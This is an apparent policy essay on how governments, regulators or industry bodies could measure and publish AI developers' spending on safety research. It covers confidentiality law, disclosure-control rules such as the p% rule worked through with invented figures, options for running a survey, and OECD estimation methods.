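Congress has both strengthened and weakened these protections. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms. Congress changed the law the next year to protect such copies. But in 1942 it had passed a wartime law that let other departments use confidential census information. A developer that expects governments to treat AI as a matter of national security might reasonably wonder how long a promise of confidentiality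 would last.

EU Regulation 223/2009 similarly limits confidential data to statistical uses unless the company unambiguously agrees to another use, and it lets each country set the penalties. In the UK, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 requires officials to arrange published figures so that no company can be identified unless it has consented in writing. Under a 2007 law, staff who unlawfully disclose a company's answers can go to prison for up to two years.

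### Whether the promise makes companies more candid

Statisticians want confidentiality partly because they expect it to improve the answers. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting statistics, describes a company that realises a rival can work out its figure from a published table. The company may refuse to answer next time or, if the law compels it to answer, give an inaccurate figure. Congress made much the same argument in CIPSEA, finding that declining trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete.

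Experiments give this argument only modest support. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a review of the experimental literature, found that stronger promises did not generally improve response, though there was a small but statistically significant improvement when the questions were sensitive. *Experimental studies of disclosure risk, disclosure harm, topic sensitivity, and survey participation* found that describing the harm disclosure could cause affected whether people took part, but giving specific information about the risk of disclosure did not.

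Most of this research studied people answering for themselves, and companies may behave differently. A company's lawyers will think of the possible harm without prompting, and they will probably read the promise of confidentiality more closely than an individual would. The experiments found an effect for sensitive questions, and a question about safety spending would be sensitive at most developers.

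Companies seem to care who sees their answers. In the 1970s, about 180 of them joined a lawsuit against an FTC survey that covered R&D along with sales and profits, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005). They questioned whether a law enforcement agency would use the data only for statistics. They also disputed the FTC's legal authority and the quality of the data, so fear of disclosure may not have been their main reason.

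Confidentiality also lets a statistical office ask for more than companies publish. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) asks for R&D expense even if the amount is too small to matter in a company's financial statements. Confidentiality probably makes answers about safety spending somewhat better, though it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and I know of no experiment that tests its effect on R&D surveys.

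### Three rules for withholding a total

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of companies for each published total. A total for one company is that company's answer, and in a total for two, each can subtract its own answer to get the other's. The usual minimum is therefore three. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* finds that three is the only threshold with a solid statistical foundation, and that people use ten mainly because others do. Higher thresholds can increase the risk of disclosure in some cases.

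Requiring a minimum number of companies in each total doesn't prevent someone from closely estimating one company's figure. sdcTools gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which accounts for 99% of the turnover. The region's total meets a minimum of three, or of ten, but anyone who knows the area can use it to estimate the big company's turnover closely.

A dominance rule withholds a total if the largest *n* companies account for more than *k*% of it. If the rule checks only the largest company, the second largest can still estimate that company's figure closely. Suppose two companies report $50,000 and $49,000 out of a total of $100,000. The largest accounts for half, so the total passes even a fairly strict limit. But the second company can subtract its own $49,000 from the total and learn that the largest reported at most $51,000, which is only 2% too high.

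The *p*% rule starts from this calculation. Call the total *X*, the largest answer *x*₁ and the second largest *x*₂. The second company knows *X* and *x*₂, so it can estimate the largest answer as *X* − *x*₂. This estimate is too high by whatever all the smaller companies reported, which is *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂. The office withholds the total if this error is less than *p*% of the largest answer:

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* / 100) × *x*₁

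The office only has to check how closely the second-largest company can estimate the largest company's figure, because any other company that subtracts its own answer from the total to estimate a rival's will have a larger percentage error. Companies that pool their answers, or an adviser who works for several of them, could estimate more accurately. Offices that consider this likely can use a stricter version of the rule.

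The handbook recommends the *p*% rule over a limit on the top two companies' share. The *p*% rule compares the error in an estimate of a company's figure with that figure. The limit compares the same error with the total, which tends to make offices withhold more than necessary. Offices keep *p* and *k* secret because knowing them could help someone narrow down a withheld figure.

### Five developers

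Suppose that five developers report the following spending on safety research.

| Developer | Safety research |
|---|---|
| A | $500m |
| B | $300m |
| C | $60m |
| D | $30m |
| E | $10m |
| Total | $900m |

(These figures are invented, as are the values of *p* and *k* below.)

If the office publishes the total, B can subtract its own $300 million and estimate A's spending at $600 million. A actually spent $500 million, so B's estimate is 20% too high because it includes the $100 million that C, D and E spent together.

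| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least three companies | There are five | Publish |
| *p*% rule, *p* = 10 | $100m is more than 10% of $500m ($50m) | Publish |
| *p*% rule, *p* = 25 | $100m is less than 25% of $500m ($125m) | Withhold |
| Top two companies at most 85% | $800m of $900m is 89% | Withhold |

Whether the office publishes a total therefore depends on how close an estimate it will allow. An office could defend either value of *p*. If A's safety budget is a closely guarded secret, an estimate within 20% might be too close. But B may already know nearly as much from hiring A's former staff.

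If B could estimate the smaller developers' combined $100 million to within $30 million, it could estimate A's spending to within $30 million too, or 6% rather than 20%. An extended version of the *p*% rule allows for such knowledge. It would be a sensible choice for AI, because developers follow one another's papers and hiring closely.

Voluntary announcements are a bigger problem. If C, D and E each published their own figures, A and B could each work out the other's spending exactly. The office can't stop a company from announcing its own figure and may not learn of the announcement in time.

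An office surveying every developer would also lose some of the protection that sampling provides. When a total is estimated from a sample of a much larger population, a rival that subtracts its own answer gets only an estimate of the other companies' combined figure. If there are only five developers and all of them respond, the subtraction gives the exact figure. The office must also treat units of one parent company as a single respondent. If two of Alphabet's research units answered separately, counting them as two companies would make a total seem safer to publish than it was.

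### Withholding a second figure

Withholding an unsafe total often isn't enough, because readers may be able to calculate it from other figures. Suppose that the five developers spent $15 billion on all R&D, and the office publishes that figure along with $14.1 billion for R&D other than safety. Anyone can subtract one from the other to get the missing $900 million. (These figures are invented.)

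The office therefore also has to withhold one of the other two figures, even though neither would break a rule on its own. Statisticians call this secondary suppression. They try to withhold the figures that readers will miss least, and usually try to publish the grand totals.

Hiding the exact number isn't always enough, because readers can often combine the published figures to work out the highest and lowest values it could have. With *p* = 25, the office would have to make sure that the highest value readers could work out for safety research was at least $925 million. B could then conclude only that A spent up to $625 million, which is 25% above the true figure.

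Each additional table makes it harder to protect a single company's figures. If the office published one total for all five developers and another for those with at least $20 million of safety research, anyone could subtract one from the other to get developer E's $10 million. Offices use software to look for such combinations. In a test on artificial data reported by sdcTools, the better of two methods withheld between 4% and 15% of a table's figures solely to protect other figures.

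### What NCSES withholds from its AI table

The American table of AI R&D for 2022 contains both kinds of gap. NCSES withheld the amounts for textiles and clothing, pesticides and fertilisers, soap and cleaning products, paint and adhesives, electronic shopping, transport and warehousing, and two groups of miscellaneous industries. It also withheld the total for miscellaneous manufacturing, which consists of medical equipment and a group of other manufacturers. If NCSES had included that total, readers could have subtracted the published $572 million for medical equipment to get the other manufacturers' figure.

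Readers can still estimate the withheld figures fairly closely. Subtracting the published industries from the manufacturing total leaves about $615 million for textiles and miscellaneous manufacturing together. Medical equipment accounts for $572 million of this, so textile companies and the other miscellaneous manufacturers must have done about $43 million of AI R&D between them, though the table doesn't show how much each group did.

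NCSES withheld the figure for soap and cleaning products, where about 40 companies did AI R&D, but published $538 million for missiles and space vehicles, where about 10 did, so it evidently considered more than the number of companies. Perhaps one soap company did most of that R&D, or perhaps NCSES withheld the soap figure so that readers couldn't work out the one for pesticides or paint. It uses the same symbol in either case, so outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

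These gaps do little harm to the national total of $37 billion, because the withheld industries are mostly small. In a survey of AI safety research, however, the total itself might reveal one company's figures, and withholding it would leave almost nothing to publish.

### Ways to publish more

When there are only a few companies, the simplest solution is to ask them for permission to publish the total. If A agreed despite the risk to itself, the office would only have to protect the other four. The best estimate of B's spending would be A's estimate of $400 million, which is 33% too high, so the total would pass at *p* = 25 with only A's consent.

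However, A could refuse, or agree only in years when the total looked good. CIPSEA allows an agency to release identifiable answers with a company's informed consent, but only if the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. An office that collected the answers under Title 13 would also have to check whether Title 13 forbids the release.

In European trade statistics, offices protect a company's figures only if it asks, because applying the usual automatic rules to such detailed tables would leave a large part of them blank. An office could do the same for developers and publish the total unless one of them objected. This would probably allow more figures to be published, but it promises developers less protection, and a request for protection could attract suspicion if it became known.

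The office could also publish a range. If it reported only that safety research cost between $500 million and $1 billion, B could conclude that A spent at most $700 million, which is 40% above the true figure. The office should fix its ranges in advance, because readers would otherwise take the midpoint as the answer. But fixed ranges would hide a rise from $900 million to $990 million and make a rise from $990 million to $1,010 million look dramatic. Statistical offices have worked out how to publish whole tables of ranges, but according to the handbook they haven't adopted the method, partly because most users seem to prefer actual figures.

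Ratios are often safer than amounts because readers can't add or subtract them. The office could report that safety research made up 6% of the developers' R&D. However, if their accounts showed that they spent $15 billion on R&D in total, anyone could convert the 6% into $900 million. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent would help, since safety spending could be anything from $825 million to $975 million. A ratio also doesn't show the size of the effort. If other research grew faster, safety's share would fall even in a year when developers hired hundreds of safety researchers.

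Statisticians can also add noise, which means changing the figures slightly at random. Suppose that the office multiplies each developer's answer by a secret number between 0.8 and 1.2. If it draws new numbers every year, the noise can easily hide a 10% rise or turn it into a fall. Keeping each developer's number the same is better for measuring growth. With multipliers of 1.15, 0.9, 1.1, 0.85 and 1.12, the published total is $948 million instead of $900 million. If A then spends another $100 million, the published total rises by 12%, compared with a true rise of 11%. (These figures are invented.)

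Adding noise makes published figures less exact and may reduce trust in them. A national statistical office can explain that it slightly altered thousands of minor figures to protect companies, but it would be harder to explain why it deliberately made the only official figure for AI safety research inaccurate.

Pooling countries could work well if it brought in more developers. In the example, one more developer with $25 million of safety research would let the total pass at *p* = 25, and one with $42 million would also bring the top two's share below 85%. But the countries would need legal authority to share confidential answers, and the pooled total would not show how much research each country had. Pooling years helps much less, because the same companies dominate every year. If all five developers spent the same amounts for two years, every figure would double and B's estimate of A's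 two-year spending would still be 20% too high.

An office can also pool subjects, for example by combining safety with computer security, though a total that is safe to publish may then be hard to use. In 1977 the American R&D survey had to withhold a figure for the drug industry's own R&D spending. The nearest published figure, which covered most of the chemical industry, was 3.6% of sales, according to the National Research Council. The FTC designed its survey to cover at least the four leading companies in each industry so that it could publish more detail, and it reported 10.2% for prescription drugs.

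### Letting researchers see the answers

A statistical office can let approved researchers work with companies' individual answers instead of publishing more. The Census Bureau runs secure data centres with research institutions for this. It judges each proposal by its scientific merit, feasibility, benefit to the bureau and risk of disclosure, according to NCSES. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes similar laboratories at many other statistical offices, where staff check researchers' results before release.

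A researcher with access to developers' answers could learn things that a total doesn't show, such as whether developers cut safety research when they are about to release a model. She could also compare each developer's answers with its public statements. But she couldn't publish anything that identified a developer, and with only five developers in the data, almost any detailed result might identify one.

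Hall and Long compared companies' answers to the R&D survey for 1991 and 1992 with what those companies reported in public filings. They found discrepancies due to different accounting years, research done abroad and differing definitions of R&D. Confidentiality prevented them from publishing detailed tables of the discrepancies by industry and cause, so the National Research Council still did not know precisely how the two sources were related.

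*Do Multi-R&D Establishment Firms Explain Some of the Differences in R&D Expenditures* (Baxamusa 2025) investigates gaps between survey answers and published accounts. Its abstract is public, but the Census Bureau restricts the paper itself because papers in the series may contain confidential data. *Non-reporting of R&D and Software* (Bessen 2026), in the same series, examines how often companies leave R&D questions blank and whether the survey's estimates agree with other data. Such work can help a statistical office improve its questions, but outsiders can't easily check it.

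### The field as a whole or one developer

Even a total that the office could safely publish every year would reveal little about any one developer. For example, if A cut its safety research from $500 million to $350 million in the second year while the others expanded theirs, their growth could hide the cut.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $500m | $350m |
| B | $300m | $420m |
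| C | $60m | $90m |
| D | $30m | $50m |
| E | $10m | $20m |
| Total | $900m | $930m |

(These figures are invented.)

Suppose the published total rises by 3% even though the developer with the largest programme has cut that programme by 30%. A newspaper could accurately report that safety research is growing. The statistics office would know about the cut, but an employee who told a journalist or a regulator would risk prison. Similarly, a confidential survey could have recorded how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team without letting anyone outside the office find out whether the company was keeping its promise.

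People who favour confidentiality can reply that totals are meant for other purposes, such as helping a ministry decide how much safety research to fund, which doesn't require companies' names. Publishing each developer's figure would also encourage developers to relabel other work as safety research, which could make the figures less useful for every purpose, including accountability. In confidence, a developer can admit that it doesn't know how much of its preference training was for safety, which it would be unlikely to do in public.

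The case for naming developers is that one developer's spending on safety doesn't remove the risk from a rival's dangerous model. A developer that was cutting its safety spending could even deflect criticism by pointing to a rising industry total. Supporters of disclosure can also argue that the benefits of secrecy are uncertain, since the experiments found only a small effect on response. Listed companies already publish their total R&D expense, and auditors check it.

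I think the argument for confidentiality is strongest for answers that depend on judgement, such as the safety share of a mixed project, because nobody can easily check them and the office relies on developers to answer honestly. The argument is much weaker for amounts that an auditor could trace, such as the chip-hours used by a named team. A government that wanted both kinds of information could ask for the first in confidence and require developers to publish the second.

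Under CIPSEA, a statistical agency must tell the public before it collects data if it might use that data for non-statistical purposes. It would therefore have to decide in advance whether it might name individual developers, since it can't promise confidentiality and then name one later. A developer can still publish its own answer.

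## Who could run a survey of AI safety research, and with what powers

A government could ask about AI safety in its existing R&D survey, run a separate census of AI developers, or order developers to report to an AI regulator. An industry body or a group of researchers could run a voluntary survey. The table compares these options, mainly for the United States. The times and costs are rough guesses, except those in the first column.

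| | Question in the R&D survey | Census of developers | Reports to a regulator | Voluntary survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Exists | Probably exists | Usually needs a new rule or law | None needed |
| Coverage | Companies of all kinds and larger non-profits | A dozen or so developers | Developers above a size or computing threshold | Whoever agrees to take part |
| Time to a first figure | About two years | About 18 months | One to three years | A few months |
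| Yearly cost | A small addition to a survey costing several million dollars | About $1 million | Depends on the regulator's other work | Less than $1 million |
| Who sees company figures | Statistical staff | Statistical staff | The regulator, and sometimes the public | Whoever runs the survey |

### Adding a question to the R&D survey

The Census Bureau and NCSES wouldn't need a new law to ask about AI safety research, because NCSES's mandate covers data on R&D in general. But they would need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get this approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency submits the questionnaire, its letters to respondents and a statement justifying the collection, according to a guide from AEAStat, the American Economic Association's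 committee on economic statistics.

The AI question added in 2018 took about two years to produce a figure. A test version, *Form 1 Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire*, existed by mid-2018 and asked what percentage of a company's domestic R&D was for AI. It defined AI as dealing with "the simulation of intelligent behavior in computers", a definition the agencies later replaced. In August the bureau invited comments on its plans for the survey and received none.

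The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018-2020 Supporting Statement* justified the question to OMB in one sentence, on the grounds that policymakers, researchers and the international community increasingly wanted data on AI. The bureau expected the question to add almost no work for companies, since only the 7,000 or so with more than $1 million of R&D would see it. It planned to mail the survey in February 2019 and deliver the tables between March and June 2020.

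The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* reports that the first estimate of AI R&D was $9 billion for 2018, and calls the figure conservative. That was 2% of the $441 billion of business R&D reported in NCSES's *R&D Performance, by Application Area*.

A safety question would probably meet more resistance than the 2018 question about AI, which nobody had much reason to oppose. Developers and their critics would both want to influence the definition of safety research. It would help if another agency needed the answers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), which calculates American GDP, wrote in support of merging the R&D survey into the Annual Business Survey. It listed the questions it relies on, including the one on software, and offered to help justify the survey to OMB. For AI safety, the obvious agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,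 the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

The merged survey should make it somewhat easier to add a question, because the U.S. Census Bureau and NCSES designed it to take new topics, with new questions going to OMB each year. OMB can also approve a survey before all its questions are final. In May 2025 it approved another business survey on condition that the bureau submit the final AI questions after testing them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*. Outsiders can propose questions too. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked the bureau to add a line on AI spending to a third survey.

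The BERD Survey left out non-profit organisations, some of which test AI models. The merged survey samples 8,000 non-profits alongside 222,000 businesses, but excludes non-profits with payrolls below $500,000. The sampled non-profits receive only their own short set of questions, so the agencies would have to add the safety question to that set too. They would also have to keep the question short, because the average respondent should need 1 hour and 17 minutes for the whole form, according to the notice in the Federal Register, and the draft question from earlier could take a developer days.

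Companies must answer, but the penalties are negligible for a large AI developer. Title 13 sets a fine of up to $500 for a company that doesn't answer and up to $10,000 for one that deliberately gives a false answer.

### A separate census of developers

A separate census would have room for detailed questions and could follow its own timetable. The Census Bureau and NCSES could probably run it under the same laws as the R&D survey. They would need OMB approval even if they surveyed fewer than ten developers, because federal rules presume that a survey of all or most of an industry involves at least ten respondents.

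NCSES already runs an annual survey on a similar scale, which asks each of about 40 federally funded research centres, including the national laboratories, how much it spends on R&D. It publishes the answers by name. These centres depend on public money, so they have a weaker claim to secrecy than private companies. AI developers would expect the same confidentiality as in the business R&D survey, and NCSES might then be unable to publish even the total without their consent.

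The office would also have to decide who counts as a developer. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model is easy to state, but it would exclude universities, testing labs and small companies that study other people's models. A good compromise might be to send developers the full form and add one or two questions to the general R&D survey for everyone else.

As an invented example, a census that needed five staff at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1 million a year. The Census Bureau expected the whole R&D survey to cost $5.4 million a year from 2018 to 2020, of which the National Science Foundation paid 80%.

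Britain could hold its own census under the Statistics of Trade Act. But Google DeepMind would probably account for most of the total, so the statistics office would need DeepMind's permission to publish anything useful.

### What AI laws already require

A regulator can punish a developer much more severely than a statistical office can, and it can name the developer in public. But the main AI laws in force in late 2026 don't require developers to report how much they spend on safety research.

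California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The state's public records law doesn't apply to these assessments. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must publish reports on their models' capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any outside evaluations. A developer could apparently do all of this without giving any figures for its safety staff, spending or computing power.

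The EU comes closer to asking about resources. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, and can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must document the computing power they used to train a model, but not how much they used for safety research.

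Many large developers have also signed an EU code of practice, which commits them to giving the people who manage serious risks adequate staff, money and computing power. The Commission could reasonably ask a signatory how it has done this. But the code doesn't set an amount or a method of counting, so developers' answers might not be comparable.

The UK has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement and can't order them to report anything.

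### The Defense Production Act

The US federal government has a broader power to question companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the act to send a mandatory survey to companies developing, or planning to develop, the most capable AI models.

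BIS then proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made such reports quarterly. Developers would have reported on their model training, their protections against theft, their safety test results and what they had done to improve those results. The government argued that it needed this information partly because unreliable models could cause accidents in military equipment.

The rule would have covered anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or owning a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A company that no longer met these criteria would have had to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

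The proposal listed no question about spending, though it allowed for other information about safety. BIS never put it into force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a database entry based on a copy from that November, lists it as a proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The survey power comes from the act rather than the order, so a later administration could use it again and ask about safety staff and chip-hours.

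The Defense Production Act is an unreliable basis for annual statistics. Most of its powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years. The service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) doesn't list the survey power among the exceptions. Congress had already moved the end date from September 2025 to January 2026, and then to September.

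The government evidently still considers the Defense Production Act usable. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported plans to use it in October 2026 to increase fuel production. In November, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities, according to Newsroom America.

This act would protect developers less than a statistical survey would. The act keeps their answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy is against the interest of national defence. BIS also enforces export controls, so a developer would be giving its figures to an agency that can restrict its business. The developer might answer promptly but interpret every question in its own favour.

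### Calls for a fixed share of spending

The best-known proposal is that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues made this proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). Chinese and Western scientists had asked developers for the same minimum in October 2023, at the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

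Bengio and colleagues call for research that includes ways to oversee very capable systems, understand how models work and test for dangerous abilities. These priorities are reasonable, but they don't explain how a company should count a mixed project, and the counting method could decide whether the company meets the target. The invented developer from earlier, which trained a $1 billion model, would pass with 35% if it counted the whole cost of mixed projects, but would report only about 6% if it counted just the safety share.

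Companies themselves have made vaguer promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their safety commitments, but didn't say how much would be sufficient.

None of these proposals uses the Frascati Manual, and no one appears to have published an attempt to apply it to AI safety. Anyone enforcing a fixed share would need something similar, because each developer could otherwise define safety and R&D for itself and relabel other work to reach the minimum.

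### A voluntary survey

Trade associations already survey their members about R&D. The Census Bureau cites surveys by aerospace and pharmaceutical associations, but considers them unsuitable for national totals and not detailed enough for policy decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be the natural organiser for AI. It could agree on a form and collect the answers within months. But its members would write the definition of safety research by which the public judged them, and the survey would miss developers outside the forum.

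Independent researchers would have less of a conflict of interest, but they couldn't make anyone answer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sends developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, and some haven't returned it. Researchers also couldn't offer CIPSEA's protection, so a court might order them to hand over a developer's answers.

An industry survey could break competition law if it helped rivals coordinate their budgets. American regulators used to say that they wouldn't normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. They wrote this guidance for health care, though other industries relied on it too, and withdrew it in 2023. A safety survey might have failed the 25% limit anyway,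 since the largest of the five developers in the earlier example accounted for 56% of the total.

Developers have had more reason to worry about competition law since September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. A cautious lawyer might advise against even reporting safety budgets to a third party, though that is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

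The Defense Production Act may offer a way around the problem. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. A confidential government survey is simpler, because companies would answer the government rather than make an agreement with one another.

### Estimates that don't require a survey

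The OECD and the European Commission have estimated AI investment without asking companies anything. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, started from official totals for broad kinds of spending. They multiplied each total by a coefficient, meaning the share they could attribute to AI. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains that the coefficients for R&D came from AI's share of a country's patents and scientific publications. If a country spent €50 billion on R&D and its coefficient was 8%, its estimated AI R&D would be €4 billion. (These figures are invented.)

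Fonteneau and colleagues estimated AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, or between €220 billion and €294 billion under different assumptions. R&D made up 13% of this, about €33 billion. The largest category was skills, which includes the pay of computing specialists and university teachers.

An earlier Commission estimate for 2020 was no more than €16 billion. Some of the increase was real, but most of it must come from counting more kinds of spending. The choice of what to count matters for policy because the EU had set a target of €20 billion a year by 2030. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes this target as largely met in 2023, citing an estimate almost 13 times the target.

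The American survey provides a rough check on the method. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate US investment in AI R&D at about €90 billion (roughly $97 billion) in 2023. Businesses perform about 77% of all American R&D, and if they perform the same share of AI R&D, their part would be $75 billion. NCSES's survey figure was $64.8 billion. The two figures are surprisingly close for such different methods, though more than half of the survey figure was estimated to fill in missing answers.

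Coefficients would work much less well for safety research at AI developers. A company has little reason to patent a way to make its model refuse dangerous requests, and the share of its published papers that are about safety is a poor guide to how much of its spending goes to safety.

Fonteneau and colleagues avoided a survey partly because so many public and private organisations invest in AI. That is a good reason not to survey AI investment in general, but a much weaker reason not to survey safety research at a dozen developers.

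The OECD has also tried to find AI research by searching project descriptions. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* covers 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. The researchers began with existing lists of AI terms, then used a language model to find words with similar uses in AI journals and project descriptions, and removed those that were too ambiguous. A project counted if its description contained one clear term, such as "machine learning", or two less certain ones. "Neural network" was less certain because it can refer to a brain.

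Government funding for AI research, measured this way, rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. The true growth was somewhat smaller, because some databases didn't cover the early years. A similar search could find public grants for AI safety, although it would have to use the terms "safety" and "alignment" carefully because both have many other meanings.

Safety research that developers fund themselves isn't in these grant databases, because they don't apply for grants to do it. For records it can't see, the OECD sends code to an agency, which runs it on its confidential files and returns only the totals. A developer could run such code on its internal project plans, but it would then know the search terms and could write its next plans to match. Someone independent would therefore have to read a sample of the plans.

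### Chinese developers and the OECD's role

The American R&D survey covers only companies with operations in the United States, so it would miss the safety research of most Chinese developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, but the Commission could ask only for information relevant to compliance, and a Chinese developer could stop offering its model there.

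China's National Bureau of Statistics is much better placed to ask companies about AI safety research. It already surveys them about R&D, using almost the same definition as the Frascati Manual, and they are legally required to answer. But both China and the United States treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, so the bureau may not want to publish a figure that rivals could study. Fonteneau and colleagues find that information on AI investment is even scarcer for China than for other countries. They cite an estimate that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made by applying AI's share of research funding programmes to China's official R&D figures.

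The OECD is the natural organisation to pool countries' results. Its working party on science indicators, NESTI, could agree on a common question, and the Census Bureau already prepares special tables for the OECD from American R&D data. Statistical offices will have to look at AI again soon anyway, because the 2025 revision of the national accounts rules makes AI investment a priority and experts are still working out how to measure it.

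In a project called microBeRD, national statistical offices already run the OECD's code on companies' confidential survey answers. This lets the OECD analyze the answers despite laws against sharing them, but it doesn't help a country with only one large developer.

Countries could add up their totals without showing them to one another. To use invented figures, suppose Britain spends $150 million on safety research, France $50 million and the United States $900 million. Britain adds a secret number, $4,000 million, to its total and gives France the result, $4,150 million. France adds its $50 million and passes on $4,200 million. The United States adds its $900 million and returns $5,100 million to Britain, which subtracts the secret number and publishes a total of $1,100 million. No country has seen another's figure, though the United States can subtract its own from the total and learn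 that Britain and France spent $200 million between them. With more countries, such subtraction would reveal less.

The OECD can also ask developers directly. Since 2025 it has run a voluntary reporting scheme based on the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. In one section of the form, companies describe in prose how they support research and investment in AI safety, and the OECD publishes their answers by name. Adding boxes for safety staff and chip-hours, with a common definition, would probably be the quickest way to get comparable figures from several countries. However, developers could leave the boxes blank, and nobody would check the numbers they did provide.
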